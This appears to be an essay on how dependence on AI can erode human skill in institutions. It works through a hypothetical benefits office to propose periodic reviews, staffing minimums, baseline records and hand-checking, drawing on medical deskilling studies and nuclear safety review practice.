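After adjustment, neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed. The trial could have missed a modest decline, particularly among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

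The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is withdrawn. That would be reassuring for doctors, but an office whose AI fails may have to work without it the next day, before any loss has had time to disappear.

Other medical evidence is mostly reassuring but weak. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, welcomes a study in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that this study lasted three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but it studied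 only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

Experiments outside medicine show a clearer short-term effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials in which 1,222 people worked on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but once it was removed they did worse and gave up more easily. According to *Brainrot* (2026), a study by Shen and Tamkin with 52 participants found that novice software engineers with access to AI understood less and were worse at finding faults in code, especially if they used the AI passively.

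*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the researchers removed the help. How much people kept reasoning for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked. These experiments cover people learning or practising a task over a short time, so they are limited evidence about professionals with 20 years' experience.

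Habits can change quickly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that the share using AI for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. But these figures seem to be self-reported, and they can't show whether anyone's skill declined.

The claim that long use of AI makes experienced staff worse at their jobs is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it is false, an institution can lose its ability to work without AI if skilled people leave and their successors never learn to do so.

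### A benefits office with 100,000 claims

A benefits office might start with a pilot in which AI decides 10% of claims, then raise that share steadily to 90% over the next five years. The share would grow by about 1.3 percentage points a month, so an alarm set at 2 points a month would never go off.

Without AI, an officer can decide eight claims a day, or 1,760 over a year of 220 working days. The office doesn't replace most of the officers who leave, and newcomers learn only to check the AI's answers, so the number of officers who can decide a claim unaided falls from 60 to 12.

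| | At the start | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI decides | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Claims left to staff | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Officers able to decide unaided | 60 | 12 |
| Claims they could decide in a year | 105,600 | 21,120 |
| Claims undecided after a year without AI | 0 | 78,880 |

The office seems to have plenty of skilled staff from day to day, because the 12 officers could decide twice as many claims as the AI leaves to them. The shortage would appear only if the AI stopped, so a manager might reasonably propose cutting the number of officers to eight.

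No one seems to have published a full scheme for reviewing an AI-dependent institution. The steps below are inferred from the periodic safety review of nuclear plants, with some additions from dam safety and medicine.

### Recording the baseline

The office should record its starting point before it extends the pilot, because it can't reconstruct that record later. It would count the officers who can decide claims unaided and measure their speed and accuracy. It would also keep 1,000 decided claims with the claimants' original papers and the officers' reasons, plus figures on how many people appealed and won. In the Polish study, a longer record from before the AI arrived would have shown whether 28.4% was typical or came from a few unusually good months.

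The office would then agree with an outside reviewer, such as a national audit office, on the minimum work it must be able to do without AI. The office would need 57 officers to be able to decide all 100,000 claims by hand, and it would have fewer than that within about four months. A more realistic minimum might cover the 40,000 claims a year from people with no other income, which would take 23 officers.

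The minimum of 23 officers helps to set the date of the first review. If the office loses officers at a steady rate and ordinary turnover can hide a loss of five, the decline becomes detectable after about six months. The number of officers falls below the minimum after about 46 months. Setting the interval at half the time between those two points, as in the rule for aircraft cracks, gives a review every 20 months.

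At 20 months, reviewers would find 44 officers who could decide unaided, and could warn the office that it would fall below its own minimum in a little over two years. If the first review took place after five years, reviewers would find 12 such officers.

### Testing the staff and reopening the claims

Separate teams would examine the six subjects in the earlier table. The team looking at skill would have officers decide claims with the AI switched off, and compare their results with the baseline. It should choose the officers and dates at random and announce them only shortly beforehand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 3% to 6%, the team would need about 750 claims at the baseline and another 750 at the review. Twelve officers could decide that many in about eight working days.

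The colonoscopy studies suggest testing staff in two ways. Having officers handle some claims without AI on an ordinary day, while the office still uses it for others, shows how the office would cope if the system suddenly failed. Keeping the AI off for one group of officers for several weeks would then show whether their skill came back with practice.

Another team would reassess from scratch the case for delegating each task to the AI. For example, managers might have approved a pilot for simple renewals, then extended it to new claims and later to disability claims, each time citing the good results of the previous stage. The team would ask what evidence there was that the AI could decide disability claims. To test whether it could, officers who hadn't seen the AI's answers would decide 1,000 of the claims again from the claimants' papers.

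Suppose the AI got 500 of its 10,000 claims wrong in the pilot year, and staff corrected 400 of them. Five years later, it gets 3,150 of 90,000 wrong, and staff correct only 450. The AI's error rate has fallen from 5% to 3.5%, but staff now catch 14% of its mistakes instead of 80%, and the number they miss has risen from 100 to 2,700.

The office's overall accuracy would hardly reveal this. If officers make mistakes in 3% of the claims they decide themselves, the office as a whole made 2,800 mistakes in the pilot year and makes 3,000 now. But the old mistakes came from 60 people with different habits, whereas most of the new ones come from one system and may repeatedly affect the same kind of claimant. Reviewers might see that pattern if they re-decided a sample of claims.

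### Combining the findings and setting deadlines

After five years, the skill team reports that 12 officers can still decide claims unaided. The appeals team notes that the same 12 officers hear all the appeals. The supplier team finds that the contract doesn't let the office return to an earlier version of the AI if a new one is faulty. Each team might consider its own finding manageable.

Together, these findings mean that a bad update could force the office to switch off the AI and would also lead to many appeals. If 8,000 people appealed and each appeal took as long as a claim, the office would have 48,000 urgent cases in a year and need 28 officers to handle them. The agreed minimum of 23 was too low even at the start because nobody had allowed for the appeals.

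The review should end with a plan that has a deadline, such as two years to get back to 28 officers. If each officer can train one newcomer a year, 12 officers would become 24 after one year and pass 28 during the second. Starting from three officers, the same recovery would take more than three years, so an early review makes repair faster as well as cheaper.

The office could keep 28 officers in practice by dividing among them the 10,000 claims it still leaves to people. Each officer would decide about 357 a year, roughly one day's work a week, and could spend the rest of the week helping claimants with their applications. The AI probably leaves mainly unusual claims, so the office should mix in ordinary ones at random. The next review would test whether one day a week is enough to preserve the skill, which is unknown.

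Software could help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant when the software gave them feedback on how they were using the assistant. An office could also make officers enter their own provisional decision before they see the AI's. This suggestion is an inference from the logic-puzzle experiment, and officers in a hurry might type anything to get to the AI's answer.

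### When switching off is too expensive

By the fifth year, ordering the office to stop using AI would leave almost 79,000 people a year without a decision. Nobody would therefore believe a regulator who threatened to do it, just as nobody expected Texas to stop licensing doctors.

A better sanction would bar the office from raising the AI's share of claims or letting go any more of its skilled officers until it had passed its latest review. If it missed a repair deadline, it would have to move claims from the AI back to its officers, starting with the type that had the worst errors. The penalty is credible because the office could keep paying people while it complied.

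The office might well be right to depend on the AI, but there is still a case for paying for spare human capacity, which some will call a waste if the AI is better at the job. The minimum of 28 officers is meant to work like a hospital's backup generators, which power the equipment that patients can't do without. It costs much less than staffing the whole office for a return to paper.

But freezing growth only works while the institution still has skilled employees. If it holds its first review after the last of them have left, nobody can train their successors, and perhaps nobody can judge the AI's answers. It could hire people from elsewhere, unless every similar office had also let its skilled staff go. In that case, no review could quickly make it safe to withdraw the AI.

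### When the reviewers use the same AI

Reviewers facing millions of pages of records will probably use AI to read them. If they use the same model as the office under review, it may misread a claim the same way both times, and the reviewers may miss the error. A different supplier's model would help somewhat, but companies train their models on much of the same material, so the two may make similar mistakes.

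The best protection is to do part of the review by hand. Re-deciding 1,000 claims would take one officer about 125 working days, which an office of this size could manage. The audit office could also plant known errors in the files and count how many the AI-assisted reviewers find. If they found only 60%, readers would know how much to trust the rest of the report.

Checking decisions by hand works for benefit claims because a trained person can read the papers and decide what the law requires. It works much less well if no person can judge the answer, as might happen with a fraud model that weighs thousands of signals or an AI system that does advanced research. Reviewers could then check only the outcomes, some of which take years to appear, and it isn't clear what would solve that problem.

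### When the standard has moved

Suppose the AI refuses claims from people who don't answer one letter, whereas officers used to send a reminder. Staff stop overruling these refusals, and in the third year the office rewrites its guidance to match. Reviewers who relied on the current guidance would count every such refusal as correct.

Reviewers could run the 1,000 baseline claims through the present system, which would expose this change because some of those claimants received their money after a reminder. They could ask the office to justify each different result. They could also require a list of all changes to the guidance, with the reasons and the name of whoever approved them. An appeal judge and a group representing claimants could then decide some cases from the law, without seeing the guidance.

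However, a fixed baseline shows only that something has changed. Parliament may have amended the law, or the old officers may have been too generous. The judges and claimants who have to assess the change may also have become used to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to influence culture, and if it changes what people regard as fair treatment, even an outside panel will apply the new standard. Keeping the old reasons on file would not settle whether the change was right, but it would at least let people argue about it.

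### When competitors don't stop

An insurer that pays 28 people to stay in practice, when its rivals pay none, has higher costs every year in return for protection it may never need. Its managers would have good reason to persuade the reviewers that a smaller number was enough. A benefits office has no competitors, but a finance ministry that wants savings can exert similar pressure.

Within one country, the law can deal with much of this by imposing the same minimum on every insurer on the same date, so that the cost puts no domestic firm at a disadvantage. Regulators would have to check that firms didn't all count the same freelance experts as their reserve.

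The difficulty is greater between countries, especially in military work. An army that slowed down to keep its officers in practice might fear losing to one that didn't, and would be unlikely to let foreigners inspect its reviews. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic that governments and AI companies could coordinate, because only a few of them lead the field and they would have strong reasons not to lose control. But Anthropic has given up its promise to keep risks acceptable whatever its competitors do, which suggests that having few rivals isn't enough. A scheduled review could show a government how dependent its forces had become on AI, but to do much about it safely, the government would probably need a verifiable agreement with its rivals.
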